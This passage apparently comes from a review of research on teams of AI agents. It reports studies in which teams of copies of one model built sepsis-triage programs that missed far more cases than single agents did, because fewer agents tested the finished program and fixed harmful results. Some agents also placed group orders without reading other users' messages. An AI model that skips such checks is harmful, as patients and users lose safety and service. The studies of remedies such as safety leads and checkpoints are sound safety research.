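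A larger group also has more people who might act, so diffusion of responsibility makes it less safe only if the effect is strong enough to outweigh those extra chances. Suppose a person alone would act 80 per cent of the time. Nine people deciding independently would match that if each had about a 16 per cent chance of acting. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would act would fall to 61 per cent (1 − 0.9⁹). Nine copies of one AI model are unlikely to decide independently, so adding copies may give less protection than adding people.

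In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in teams of agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

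In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, who could not message one another. Every member of a team ran on the same Claude model. With all five models tested, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

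In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave on another.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated improvement in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across models.

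| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document first | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Naming a safety lead, who could change any file in the project, was enough for the team to match a single agent on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

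To look for the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task they accounted for 16 per cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so they cannot be sure that less checking caused the gap, even on the sepsis task.

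Diffusion of responsibility transfers well to human-AI teams as a concept, since researchers can count who checks and who acts. The cause may differ, because a bystander has no assigned job, whereas the manager had given each coder a narrow one, and sticking to it was a reasonable way to follow instructions.

### One agent for each person, or one for everybody

The agents in Srinivasan's teams all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

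The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The scores for the computing budget and the code release are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic scores are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| What users share | One agent for everybody | One agent each | What helped the separate agents |
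|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | A lead agent |
| Queue for a code release | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84, 74 | 71, 65 | Stricter booking instructions |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, or from an average of about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this drop, although the small and large teams worked on different scenarios. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size.

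A lead did not help the personal assistants, because they had a different problem. An agent often placed the group's order before reading a message containing another user's request. The message had nearly always been sent, but it was in the agent's working context in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73 per cent of the attempts with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when they were rerun without it.

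More communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another did better than those that could (81 per cent against 70). They could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough awareness without messages.

These results favour a shared agent when the goal is the best total outcome for the group. A user whose job has low priority might still prefer her own agent. People from different organisations may also be unwilling to give one agent all their private information.

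### Which human remedies have researchers tested?

Agents filled every working role in these experiments on handoffs, safety leads and shared resources, so the results are better evidence of how agents work with each other than of how they work with people.

| Remedy from human teams | Tests with agents | Evidence with people and agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Helped with some tasks, and more reliably when combined with a safety document | Recommended, not tested |
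| Written handoff | Saved steps, but the best content depended on which model took over | Observed in one scientific team |
| Checkpoint | A check for unread messages helped, while peer review was unreliable | Users' accounts and proposals |
| Regular review of shared records | Correcting an outdated line stopped agents using the old location | Recommended, not tested |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises teams to maintain shared context files as carefully as system configuration. *ParallelPilot* tests a tool for keeping track of several coding agents. The 16 developers who tried it said that it made them more aware of what was going on and helped them resume interrupted work. These are their own impressions from short sessions.

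*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that before a long project starts, the person and the AI system agree on when the system should check in, such as after it finishes an outline or when it finds an ambiguous case. Participants wanted control without constant interruptions, so the check-ins would have to be infrequent and easy to answer.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports similar preferences among users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Checkpoints worked when people set limits before the agent started or reviewed the result afterwards. One user let the agent draft messages but required human approval before it sent any. Users objected when the agent asked them to reapprove a step or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. One had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step because the agent's approval requests never appeared on the screen.
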